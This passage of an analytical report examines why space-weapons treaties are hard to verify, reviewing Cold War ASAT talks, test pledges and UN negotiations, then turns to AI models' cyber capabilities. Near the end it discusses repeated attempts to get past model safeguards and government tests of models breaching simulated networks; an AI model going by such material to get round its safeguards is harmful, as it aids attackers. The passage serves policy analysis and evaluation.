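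The Soviet description of the Shuttle was accurate. In November 1984 a Shuttle crew captured two stranded communications satellites and brought them back to Earth. The Shuttle would still have made a poor weapon, because it carried a crew, could reach only low orbits, and launched in public view. An American promise not to use it against satellites was probably sincere, but nobody could have verified that promise by examining the vehicle.

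The negotiators looked for ways around the problem. Gleason reports that the United States wanted to limit only dedicated weapons that an observer could recognize as such. Other proposals would have barred countries from touching one another's satellites or changing their orbits. The talks ended after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

Soviet proposals in the early 1980s got no further. In a March 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that it was "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might help in principle, but they could reveal sensitive information about American armed forces and civilian space systems, which the administration called "an unacceptable risk". These objections are clear examples of the detection and disclosure problems that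 Vaynman and Volpe describe.

The last round, from 1987 to 1989, failed in much the same way. American officials stressed the importance of on-site inspection for any ASAT ban, but were unwilling to accept the security risks of letting Soviet inspectors in.

### Was verification the real obstacle?

Governments do not always give their real reasons for rejecting a treaty. One rival explanation is that the United States wanted its own anti-satellite weapon. It was developing a missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at a satellite, and in September 1985 it used one to destroy one of its own old satellites. Another is that détente, the easing of superpower tension in the 1970s, had ended.

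Vaynman and Volpe use the timing of the talks to answer the argument about détente. The ASAT talks had stalled over how to tell weapons from peaceful spacecraft well before the invasion of Afghanistan. In June 1979, while those talks were stalled, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles. They later agreed to elaborate missile inspections in the INF Treaty of 1987 and the START Treaty of 1991, but still not to an ASAT ban. Bad relations alone cannot explain why they could limit missiles but not ASATs.

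Their reply to the military-advantage explanation is more general and less convincing. They argue that a refusal to limit useful weapons does not easily explain why two states fail to agree when both would be safer without an expensive and destabilising weapon. But a government can believe it would be safer with the weapon.

Gleason offers a third explanation, drawn from the work of the historian Aaron Bateman. The Reagan administration's priority was missile defence, including interceptors in orbit. An observer could not have distinguished those interceptors from ASATs, so an ASAT ban might have limited them too. According to Gleason, this was the administration's key reason for rejecting a ban. It did not want to make this reason public and blamed verification instead.

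The dates weaken the argument about détente but not this one. The INF Treaty did not limit missile defence, so the administration could accept inspections of missiles and still refuse any limit on ASATs. Gleason's account also makes the 1984 report weaker evidence. The report shows that officials understood the verification problem, but they had another reason to emphasise it.

Gleason goes further and concludes that politics, not verification, caused the failure of Cold War negotiations. That seems too strong for 1978 and 1979, when Carter's officials wanted a ban, had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty of verification, and worried about it in private. But the dispute over the Shuttle need not have prevented an agreement, because the negotiators had already thought of narrower rules. Verification probably ruled out a comprehensive ban in every round. In the 1980s, missile defence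 removed much of the American interest in a narrower one.

### What better tracking changes

In 1979 the two superpowers' militaries held almost all the useful evidence, and each had reason to doubt what the other claimed to see. Since then, according to Gleason, the United States has added GSSAP satellites, which have patrolled near geostationary orbit since 2015, and a radar called Space Fence, which has tracked small objects since 2020. By 2024, US Space Command also had data-sharing agreements with 170 partners, including companies, universities and foreign agencies.

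The commercial data may matter most. A government accused of breaking an agreement can dismiss secret American intelligence as propaganda, but that is harder when several unconnected companies report the same engine burn, as they did for Kosmos 2612. UNIDIR notes that very small satellites and large constellations are still hard to track, that no network watches everything all the time, and that someone could tamper with the data. A court-style record of who collected and handled each measurement would help prevent tampering, but it would not fill gaps in coverage.

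Satellites can also photograph one another. True Anomaly, an American company, suggests that its Jackal satellites will be able to discern whether another spacecraft carries a weapon. This is plausible for a gun or a grappling arm on the outside, but much less so for anything inside. Inspecting a satellite in orbit also means approaching it, which is what worries its owner. Gleason suggests that a treaty could allow such inspections, with agreed notice and procedures. Owners would then have consented in advance, and could not refuse an inspection once a particular satellite aroused suspicion.

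He is too optimistic about how well the United States can already recognise weapons. He points out that American officials have publicly identified Russian weapons in orbit, which implies that they can tell weapons from other satellites. His main example is the Russian satellite that released an object at high speed in July 2020. The officials' public case rested on that release, so the example is poor evidence that they could have identified the weapon a month earlier, when it was just another military satellite.

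More tracking helps observers recognise patterns. A craft that has visited dead rocket stages for three years looks different from one that has visited missile-warning satellites. Gleason expects artificial intelligence to help by learning how satellites normally behave and flagging exceptions. Samson asks how anyone would decide what counts as anomalous, and thinks states should discuss what they regard as normal. An attacker could also use a satellite harmlessly for years, until everyone regarded it as normal, and then send it different commands.

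### Watching use instead of hardware

In August 2024 a UN group of experts from 24 states, including China, Russia and the United States, adopted a report on what a treaty against an arms race in space might contain. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), written for student delegates, reprints the report. The experts agreed that a treaty would need verification and that negotiators should consider it at every stage. They also discussed combining methods in layers, because each has gaps. Their suggestions included inspections before and after launch, sensors on the ground and in orbit, data exchanges, and procedures for settling disputes.

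In the most useful passage, which Samson quotes, the experts suggested that verifying systems with more than one use "might involve monitoring their actual use rather than only assessing their characteristics". They added that states could concentrate on the riskiest activities. Samson takes this to mean, for example, watching what happens around militarily sensitive satellites in geostationary orbit. That would be manageable because there are few such satellites.

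The three rivals' consent is some evidence that they can at least discuss monitoring use, but it does not mean that they are close to a treaty. The report lists possible elements, and the experts did not seek a common view on all of them.

Regulating how satellites are used is preferable because tracking can often reveal use without exposing a satellite's internal secrets. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe also recommend managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, though they accept that states may then be able to respond only after the damage is done.

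How much warning a victim gets depends on which behaviour a rule covers. A rule against collisions gives no warning, while a rule that operators must explain why their satellite is matching another's orbit can give several days. States could combine the two, using the approach as a warning and the collision as proof of a breach.

### Gleason's framework

Gleason has a method for choosing a rule that states can verify. He divides an arms-control negotiation into four parts:

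- The prerequisites are the political conditions for talks, such as overlapping interests and enough support at home.
- The core limits are what the treaty restricts. They can cover the number of weapons, their characteristics or the way states use them.
- The verification provisions say how each side will check. Non-intrusive methods work from a distance, while intrusive ones require access.
- The consultative mechanisms are regular meetings where the parties can raise complaints and clear up misunderstandings.

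An agreement's core limits and its verification provisions depend on each other. Negotiators propose a limit and ask whether distant sensors could check compliance. If not, they ask whether the parties trust each other enough to allow inspections. If neither method would work, they change the limit and try again.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the verification problem by banning only the nuclear tests that each side could detect from a distance. For years the superpowers could not agree to ban all tests, because an underground explosion might look like an earthquake on instruments. In 1961 the United States and Britain wanted 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would allow three. In July 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed banning only tests in the air, in space and under water, and the final negotiations took ten days.

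A similar step for space would be to ban acts that trackers can see instead of searching for hidden weapons. Gleason recommends focusing on the most threatening behaviour and on weapons that observers can distinguish, and he sees little point in limiting every satellite that can manoeuvre. The old proposal to forbid touching another country's satellite fits this recommendation fairly well, since it requires little trust and no access to anyone's factory.

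Gleason also argues that verification needn't be perfect. American policy has traditionally required only that it detect cheating before the cheating can change the strategic balance. That standard allowed a long argument under the INF Treaty. The United States first raised its concerns with Russia in May 2013, accused it of a violation in July 2014 and withdrew in August 2019. States would have much less time to argue about a violation in orbit, where a craft already beside a missile-warning satellite could disable it in minutes. A rule for those satellites would therefore have to apply before the craft arrived.

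### Proving one's own good behaviour

A government can also try to prove its good behaviour without waiting for a treaty. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, call this demonstrative verification. The government makes a specific promise, follows a published procedure and lets anyone check the result with commercial or public data.

Their clearest example is a promise to keep some missile silos empty. A public random-number generator chooses which silo the state must open, so the state cannot pick one it knows is empty. Commercial satellites then photograph it. For space, they suggest that states declare what a mission is for and share its tracking data.

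A photograph of an empty silo shows directly that a state has kept its promise about that silo. Tracking data can show that a satellite went where its operator said it would, but not that the declared purpose was its only one. A state can therefore show that it kept a promise to stay 100 km from foreign satellites much more convincingly than it can show that its satellite is harmless.

A state's general openness also affects how far others believe it. Patton and Podvig compare the American and Russian promises of the early 1990s to remove nuclear weapons from surface ships. Neither promise came with inspections. Outsiders can be sure that the United States kept its word, because its military planning and purchasing are fairly public. Russia probably did too, but outsiders are less confident because its planning is more secret. Likewise, if two operators flew identical debris removers, outsiders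 would have more confidence in the one that published its contracts and budget than in the one that published nothing.

### The limits of observation

Good sensors can settle some questions about a satellite and leave others open:

| Question | What observation can establish |
|---|---|
| Did one satellite approach another? | Usually yes, with the approximate distance and the timing of the burns |
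| Did it release an object? | Yes, if a sensor detects the new object |
| Did two satellites collide? | Usually yes, from their changed orbits and any debris, but not whether anyone intended it |
| Is a weapon hidden inside? | Rarely, unless it leaves some sign outside |
| What will the software do? | Very little until it acts |
| What is the satellite for? | Whether its conduct fits the declared purpose, but not whether it has another |

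Even the events in the first half of the table can be ambiguous. Suppose a 100 kg satellite fires a 1 kg object at 186 m/s, the speed reported for the Russian release in 2020. The recoil changes the satellite's speed by about 1.8 m/s. If it fired along its direction of flight at an altitude of 500 km, it would be about 30 km from its predicted position after one orbit. Trackers would notice that easily, but an ordinary engine burn could have the same effect. They would need to detect the second object to know that the satellite had released something.

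Inspectors could learn more by examining a satellite before launch, when they could find a gun, a laser or a suspiciously large propellant tank. But they would also see its sensors and communications equipment, which the 1984 report recommended protecting. Even a thorough inspection could not establish what the satellite would do, because its operator can send it new software once it is in orbit.

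An agreement can still be useful when purposes are hidden. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines a weapon partly by what its owner intends. Because inspectors cannot observe intentions, states declare their chemicals and facilities, and the inspectors check whether the types and quantities fit the declared purpose. Inspectors could similarly check whether a satellite meant to remove two dead rocket stages carries enough propellant to reach twenty. An honest operator might want the extra propellant as a safety margin or to extend the mission, so the inspectors would still have to decide whether to believe the operator's explanation.

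## Proposals to ban weapons, acts or effects in space

States can limit space weapons without knowing what every satellite is for, but how much they need to know depends on what they ban. They could ban an object, such as a weapon in orbit, an act, such as blowing up a satellite in a test, or an effect, such as long-lived debris or the loss of a civilian service, whatever caused it. Enforcing a ban on objects requires recognising a weapon that may look like a repair craft. A destructive test is much easier to recognise because radar can detect the pieces. When a civilian service fails, its users notice at once, but they may not know who is responsible.

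Governments have disagreed for decades about what to prohibit first. *Counterspace Capabilities* (Azcárate Ortega and Samson, 2025) traces the disagreement to 1981, when the UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on preventing an arms race in space. The Eastern bloc and Western states saw different threats. The Eastern bloc sponsored a resolution calling for a treaty against placing any weapons in space, while Western states sponsored one calling for a verifiable agreement to prohibit anti-satellite systems.

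### A treaty against weapons in orbit

Russia and China want to ban weapons from space. In 2008 they presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, and revised it in 2014. Under Article II, the parties would promise not to put "any kinds of weapons" in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. They would also promise not to use or threaten force against space objects.

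The treaty's definitions considerably narrow its ban on placing weapons in space. In the 2014 text, a weapon is a space object produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt things in space, in the air or on the ground, or to harm people. It counts as placed in space if it completes at least one orbit, or follows part of an orbit before leaving it. A direct-ascent missile never enters orbit, so states could go on building and testing such missiles. They could also keep ground-based jammers and lasers. The ban on force would protect only other states' satellites. The treaty would therefore have allowed China to destroy one of its own weather satellites with a ground-launched missile, as it did in 2007, a year before it proposed the treaty.

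The United States calls the draft "fundamentally flawed". According to Raju, it objects that the draft does not adequately define a weapon, leaves out many threats and has no robust means of verification.

The objection about the definition is correct, because it is unclear when a debris remover has been "converted" into a weapon. But the same objection would apply to almost any ban on objects.

The omission of ground-based weapons is more serious. Koplow (2021) makes the same complaint in *Apes on a Treadmill in Space*, although he strongly supports arms control. Article II is a partial answer, because it would forbid a party to fire a ground-based missile at another country's satellite. But a state with a stock of tested missiles could break that promise in minutes.

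The omission also benefits the sponsors, because their treaty would ban the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome but not the ground-based missiles that China and Russia have tested. An American government that wanted the interceptors would have reason to oppose the draft even if everyone could verify compliance, much as the Reagan administration had reason to oppose a ban in the 1980s.

Russia and China replied that states could negotiate a verification protocol after the treaty entered into force. Other governments refused to join a treaty without knowing whether they could check compliance. They were right to worry about this order, because a party that disliked inspections could block the protocol after the honest parties had already given up their weapons.

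The draft became harder to justify in September 2026, when the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States had weapons in space and would use them to defend its forces. *A New Arms Race is Threatening to Take-off* (Deen, 2026) reports that this was the first public acknowledgement of such weapons, and that Meink did not say what they were or when they reached orbit. Golden Dome's interceptors would therefore no longer be the first weapons a state had openly deployed in space.

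China then fired a weapon from a satellite. AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026) dates the test to late October. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) identifies the satellite as Shiyan-33 and reports that, according to anonymous sources, it was trying to shoot down a missile launched from Earth. Nobody outside China has established whether the shot worked. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, said China had used a launch from the ground to mask the test, so the missile may have been both a target and a decoy, or only a decoy. He called the firing a first, but it was at most China's first, because US Space Command had already described Russia's release of a fast object in 2020 as a weapon test.

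If the American account is right, China put into orbit the kind of object that its own draft treaty would ban. It broke no treaty, because the draft has never entered into force, but other states now have less reason to believe that China would give up such weapons. The American announcement did not prompt China to build the weapon, since a company photographed Shiyan-33 in orbit on 23 August, about three weeks before Meink spoke. Both countries had put their weapons into orbit before the public heard about either.

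Russia also promotes a simpler promise, not to be the first to place weapons in space, and the General Assembly has endorsed it. The promise stops restraining states once one of them has gone first, and after Meink's admission, every government can say that this has happened. Russia's public reply was milder; according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026), Moscow thought an arms race could still be avoided.

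### A pledge not to blow up satellites

The best-known ban on an act is a set of national promises not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles. Four states have destroyed satellites in this way since 2007:

| Year | State | Target | Approximate altitude | Tracked debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | China | FY-1C, an old weather satellite | 860 km | More than 3,000 pieces, most still in orbit |
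| 2008 | United States | USA-193, a failed spy satellite | 250 km | About 170 pieces, all gone within two years |
| 2019 | India | Microsat-R, a satellite launched as a target | 280 km | About 130 pieces, gone within a few years |
| 2021 | Russia | Kosmos 1408, a dead spy satellite | 480 km | More than 1,500 pieces, most since gone |

Altitude makes the difference because the thin upper air slows debris in low orbits until it falls. A low test is still not harmless, since an impact throws some fragments much higher. A fragment that gains speed Δv in the direction of flight rises, half an orbit later, by about

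gain in height = 4 × a × Δv / v

where a is the radius of the original orbit and v the orbital speed. At 280 km, a gain of 100 m/s lifts a fragment by about 340 km, well past the International Space Station, before it comes down to 280 km again. After the Russian test, the station's crew, including two Russians, had to shelter in their docked capsules.

In April 2022 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. That December the UN General Assembly called on other states to make the same promise. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. By the end of 2023 at least 37 states had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union.

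No state has carried out a destructive anti-satellite test since 2021, and the debris counts are consistent with this. In 2024 the Secure World Foundation counted 6,863 tracked pieces of debris from all such tests, with 3,133 still in orbit. By 2026 the total had risen by only 41, and 360 fewer pieces remained in orbit.

Five years without a test are weak evidence that the pledge works. The four tests took place in slightly less than 15 years, or about 0.27 a year. If tests happened at random at that rate, the chance of none in five years would be e^(−0.27 × 5), or about one in four. This model is crude, because governments do not test at random, but the earlier record is also a reason for caution. Nobody destroyed a satellite with a missile in the 21 years between the American test of 1985 and the Chinese test of 2007, although no state had made a formal pledge.

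The pledge also covers few of the states that matter. Of the four in the table, only the United States has made it, and it gave up little. It had already shown twice that it could hit a satellite, and its forces can keep practising with missile-defence interceptors, since the same equipment often works against both missiles and satellites. Azcárate Ortega and Samson point out that the American and Indian missiles were both missile-defence interceptors, and that China later fired the type it had used in 2007 at a ballistic missile. A state can also test a weapon by aiming it at an empty point in space. Most of the other states that made the pledge had no weapon that could hit a satellite and no plans to build one. Japan is a partial exception, because it operates the type of interceptor the United States adapted in 2008 and has given up the option of testing it on a satellite.

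The pledge also does not forbid states to build these missiles or use them in a war, and it does not cover weapons fired from satellites. China's test in October apparently left no debris that would endanger other spacecraft, according to *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). A state that had made the pledge could therefore have carried out the same test without breaking it. But the pledge probably did not push China or anyone else towards orbital weapons, since the Soviet Union first tested one in 1963. The pledge's main value is that the next government to blow up a satellite will have to explain why it ignored a rule that most countries support.

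### Could the pledge become a treaty?

In July 2026 Canada presented a paper on turning the pledge into an international agreement. Curtis Schmeichel, a lawyer at Canada's foreign ministry, compared the proposed agreement with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. According to VCDNP, he said that in both cases states had seen the harm the tests do, national pledges had begun to establish a norm against them, and other countries could observe a test when it happened. He added that the 1963 treaty was itself a retreat from a complete ban.

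The comparison of what trackers can see is convincing, because they can detect that a missile has broken a satellite into a thousand pieces without anyone inspecting a satellite or a factory. The history also provides a good argument for a binding treaty, separate from the question of verification. The nuclear powers observed an informal moratorium on testing from 1958 until 1961, when the Soviet Union ended it with a large series of explosions. A later American president could withdraw Harris's promise just as easily.

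The politics of the two bans are less similar. The three states that negotiated the 1963 treaty had carried out nearly all nuclear tests up to then. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but the treaty still stopped most of the fallout. A missile-test ban without Russia, China and India would bind only the United States among the four countries that have conducted such tests.

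The 1963 treaty also did not end the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more nuclear tests after it than before, almost all of them underground. A missile-test ban would probably have a similar effect, reducing debris in orbit without stopping work on anti-satellite weapons. It would still be worth having, because debris from a single test at 860 km can endanger everyone's satellites for decades.

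### Protecting orbits and civilian services

If debris is the main worry, states could ban creating it deliberately. The rule would apply to a missile, a satellite that rammed another and an explosive charge, so nobody could avoid it by moving the weapon into orbit. But negotiators would need to decide how long debris may stay in orbit. A strict limit would ban every destructive test. A limit of two years would have allowed the American test of 2008, and would encourage states to claim in advance that their debris would fall quickly.

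A debris rule would not cover jamming or cyberattacks, the methods armed forces actually use against satellites. Some governments therefore want to protect the space services that civilians use. *Space Security in Geneva* (Samson and West, 2025) gives two examples of harm to these services. In 2022 a cyberattack on Viasat's KA-SAT network cut off tens of thousands of customers across Europe and disrupted wind farms in Germany. Jamming of GPS signals has affected civilian aircraft in South Korea.

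VCDNP offered a draft rule at the UN talks in July 2026. Under it, states would not interfere with space systems if doing so would disrupt essential civilian services "across national borders", such as emergency services and air traffic control. The draft covers interference with radio signals, optical sensors and computers. The Philippines also spoke in support of services to civilians and humanitarian operations at that session, according to its space agency (PhilSA, 2026).

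This rule is more practical than a ban on weapons because an airline or a hospital can report a lost signal without revealing anything secret, and nobody has to agree on what a weapon is. It would also apply to an attacker who aimed only at an army but cut off civilians by accident. The phrase "across national borders" leaves a large gap, however, because a government could still cut off its own population.

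Finding the attacker is harder. A strong jammer can be roughly located, but a cyberattack may take months to trace. Some deliberate interference is also defensible. An army that jams satellite navigation to protect a city from drones will often affect aircraft across the border too, and few governments would give up that defence during a war. Governments would be more likely to accept a rule limited to peacetime or to a short list of services.

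The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already limits what states may do in war. An attacker must aim only at military targets, take precautions to reduce civilian harm, and avoid harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military gain. But at the UN session of July 2025, Russia suggested that the Outer Space Treaty applies international law to space only in peacetime, which would remove these protections in wartime. Italy, speaking for many states, replied that applying the law of armed conflict in space does not make war there legitimate. Russia and Iran also argued that commercial satellites supporting military operations could be legitimate targets. Samson and West note that few dispute this. Britain, Austria, Canada and the International Committee of the Red Cross replied that an attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians.

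Each of these bans would miss several of the incidents that have worried governments most:

| Incident | Ban on weapons in orbit | Ban on destructive missile tests | Ban on lasting debris or loss of civilian services |
|---|---|---|---|
| China destroys its own satellite, 2007 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Russia releases a fast object in orbit, 2020 | Yes, if the object was a weapon | No | No |
| Hackers attack Viasat's network, 2022 | Probably not, since they attacked it from the ground | No | Yes |
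| Kosmos 2612 approaches ICEYE-X36, 2026 | Only if it carried a weapon | No | No |
| China fires an interceptor from orbit, 2026 | Yes | No | No |

Of the three proposed bans, only the ban on objects would cover the newest weapons, and it is the hardest to verify. None of them would reliably have covered Kosmos 2612, which is why some states also want rules on approaches to other satellites.

### Treaty first

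China, Russia and many developing countries want to begin with a binding treaty. They can point out that a government can drop a voluntary promise at any time, and that many political declarations have been short-lived. They can also object that discussing "responsible behaviour" encourages the countries with the most satellites to judge everyone else. China told the July 2025 session that delegates should instead discuss what is legal or illegal.

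Timing also favors these proposals, because states find it much easier to give up a weapon before their armed forces depend on it. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit came early enough to work. If states keep agreeing on norms instead of bans while their engineers build interceptors, there may soon be too many weapons in orbit for anyone to agree to remove them.

But this chance may already have gone, now that the United States admits to having weapons in orbit and China has apparently fired one. Treaties are also slow, and Koplow notes that states have concluded no major space treaty since 1979. Seeking a treaty first could easily mean another decade without new rules, and the states with the most active weapons programmes would lose the least by waiting.

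### Conduct first

Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and most European states prefer to start with voluntary rules on behaviour. The reasoning is that states should adopt what they can agree on now and find out whether it works. VCDNP's *A Results Oriented and Form Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2026) proposes that they later write the successful measures into a comprehensive treaty, which more countries could join over time. (PAROS, the prevention of an arms race in outer space, is the UN's name for this agenda.)

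In 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1967 states made that commitment binding in the Outer Space Treaty, which Canada's paper uses as one of its case studies. This is a good precedent for turning a resolution into a treaty, but it is less encouraging for rules that the major powers have rejected, since both superpowers supported the 1963 resolution.

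Supporters of a treaty fear that voluntary rules will become a substitute for one. VCDNP accepts that this concern deserves a serious answer. It also concedes that few if any of the measures under discussion have become part of national regulations. A government that wants a rule on debris or on approaching other satellites can already write it into its satellite licences and military orders, and its rivals have little reason to take its speeches in Geneva seriously if it has not done so.

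### Deterrence first

The American government now puts more weight on deterrence, which means persuading enemies that an attack would fail or do them more harm than good. Meink made the case for it in December 2026. He said the United States and its allies had held back their own space weapons in the hope that others would too, but rivals kept testing, and it eventually became irresponsible not to prepare a defence. He announced the American weapons partly as a message to those rivals, who could not be deterred by weapons they didn't know about.

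This argument does not depend on trusting Russia or China, or on solving the verification problem. It also provides a reply to supporters of treaties, since American restraint did not stop China from building an interceptor. But outsiders cannot test the claim about restraint well, because Meink has not said what the American weapons are or how long they have been in orbit.

Koplow wrote the best reply five years earlier, arguing that deterrence, which helped to prevent nuclear war, works less well in space. His title comes from a 1975 article in which Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms negotiator, compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill, each copying the other's nuclear weapons and getting nowhere.

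His first reason concerns retaliation. If Russia destroyed an American satellite and the United States destroyed a Russian one in return, the exchange would hurt the United States more, because it relies on satellites more than any rival does. The United States would also run out of targets first. Retaliating against bases on the ground would avoid these problems, but it would mean killing people in response to an attack that might have killed nobody. That could be disproportionate and widen the war.

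It is also difficult to protect satellites well enough to discourage an attack, because they cannot carry much armour or dodge a fast weapon. Koplow accepts that a country can reduce its losses by using many small satellites instead of a few expensive ones, but he doubts that this can make an attack pointless.

He thinks arms control has better prospects in space than it had with nuclear weapons. When he wrote, only four states had tested weapons that destroy satellites by impact, and none had used one in combat. The United States, Russia and China had carried out 61 anti-satellite tests between them, compared with 1,790 nuclear tests. All three also had something to gain from arms control, because the United States had the most satellites to protect and Russia and China had reason to fear an American technological lead.

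Parts of this argument are now out of date. Large constellations have made many services much harder to destroy. Ukraine, for example, has access to more than 70 ICEYE satellites, and Meink said the American military was launching more than 200 satellites in the last three months of 2026. China also depends more on its own satellites than it did in 2021, so retaliation in kind would hurt it more. Koplow's argument still holds for the few large satellites that detect missile launches, which no country can replace quickly.

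His comparison with nuclear weapons also overlooks the conditions under which nuclear arms control succeeded. Both superpowers had already built enormous arsenals and become frightened of them, and arms control often relied on counting objects that satellites could photograph. Anti-satellite weapons are fewer but much easier to hide. The low number of tests makes a test ban more plausible, but it does little to show that states could agree to ban the weapons themselves.

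A government can combine deterrence with rules on conduct. The United States could keep its orbital weapons, hold to its pledge against destructive tests and support a treaty that made the pledge binding. Tests that filled orbit with debris would damage its own satellites and weapons along with everyone else's. This approach would not satisfy countries that want space free of weapons, but the three major powers would have to give up only destructive tests, which already harm them.

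### The UN talks since 2022

The Conference on Disarmament has failed to agree on a programme of work for most of the past three decades, so states have moved much of the discussion to temporary groups. One of these, an open-ended working group, discussed norms of responsible behaviour in 2022 and 2023. At its third session, delegates considered possible norms and how these might contribute to a treaty, according to *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace-research institute. The group ended on 1 September 2023 without agreeing on a final report or even a procedural one, which Project Ploughshares (2025) called "the worst possible outcome".

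The separate expert group on a possible treaty did better, adopting its report in August 2024. The General Assembly then faced two rival plans for new working groups, one on norms and one on a treaty. Brazil and Egypt led an effort to merge the plans, and the Assembly set up a single group on 2 December 2024, according to the UN General Assembly's *Open-ended Working Group on the Prevention of an Arms Race* (2024).

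The two camps kept disagreeing after they joined the same group. At the first session, in April 2025, delegates spent the week arguing about the agenda and about whether outside organisations could attend. Experts cited by Raju said that Russia kept raising procedural objections. In July the group adopted an agenda with one track for possible legal obligations and another for voluntary measures. Many topics appear on both tracks, which wastes time but allowed each side to stay without conceding that the other's approach was right.

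Under a much less generous compromise, outside organisations needed approval in advance and could make one statement, on the last day. An unnamed state vetoed the participation of a Swiss research centre, and the International Committee of the Red Cross was the only outside organisation to speak. The American delegation said almost nothing, and nobody mentioned Golden Dome by name.

In November 2025 the United States and Israel were the only states to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space, and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation objected to the resolution's mention of the Russian-Chinese draft treaty, calling the treaty "a failure". The first Trump administration had voted against the resolution in 2018 for much the same reason, saying it was "hollow and hypocritical" to seek peace through a proposal from two countries that were developing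 weapons for space. The administration had a point about Russia and China, but voting against the whole resolution made it easier for them to present the United States as the main obstacle.

The third session, from 6 to 10 July 2026, was more productive. Delegates had the drafts from Pakistan and VCDNP to work from, as well as Canada's paper. Sarah Erickson, a researcher at UNIDIR, advised them that some commitments may be easier to accept as duties to act and others as prohibitions. The distinction matters because a government that will not promise to stop approaching other satellites might still promise to answer when their operators call.

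The group met again in November, within weeks of China's test. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense report, says the second year of talks produced "arguably very little". Jessica West of Project Ploughshares said the opposing governments were so divided that they seemed to be living in two different worlds.

The group is halfway through its term, and its recommendations are due in mid-2028. Because it works by consensus, any of the three major powers can block them. States that want a treaty against destructive missile tests could negotiate one elsewhere without waiting for the group, and leave it open for Russia, China and India to join later.

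## Protective AI and the problem of checking its purpose

Governments that argue about space weapons can track the satellites, but they may not know where a protective AI system is running. Protective AI is AI that someone deploys to prevent harm but could also use to attack. The main example today is cyber defence, in which AI models look for software flaws so that the owners can fix them.

To repair software, someone usually has to find a possible flaw, show that an intruder could exploit it, write a correction called a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else, and get users to install it. An attacker needs only the first two steps. Defenders can't easily skip the second, because a large program may have thousands of suspected flaws, and engineers use working demonstrations to decide which ones to fix first. A model that is useful for repairing software therefore has much of the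 skill needed to break into it.

Both uses are growing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software written for red teaming, which means attacking a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. They could use the software as it was, because an intrusion involves much the same work without permission.

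### Project Glasswing and its successors

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software before attackers had anything as good.

That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This is awkward for a defensive programme, because defenders need to find flaws, and the best-documented gain was in exploiting them, which helps attackers most. The programme still has some use, because a model that can prove which flaws are dangerous saves engineers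 a lot of time.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. After about two months of controlling who could use a model this capable, the company switched to controlling what people could ask of it.

Anthropic could not control its competitors. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. But the results are enough to show that a second company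 had a model in the same range.

Safeguards on a public model are weak in a different way, because people can keep trying to get round them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in tests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts the failure rate by about four-fifths. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In practice, OpenAI can spot a user who keeps trying, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. The safeguard therefore depends on the company monitoring its users as well as on the model's refusals.

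### What the 2026 tests measured

The AI Security Institute's April test used a small, weakly defended network with a way in that the designers had planted. It then spent five months building a much harder one, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The new network had strong defences and no planted way in, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as finding out whether a model could discover and use a route through such a network on its own. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

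| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
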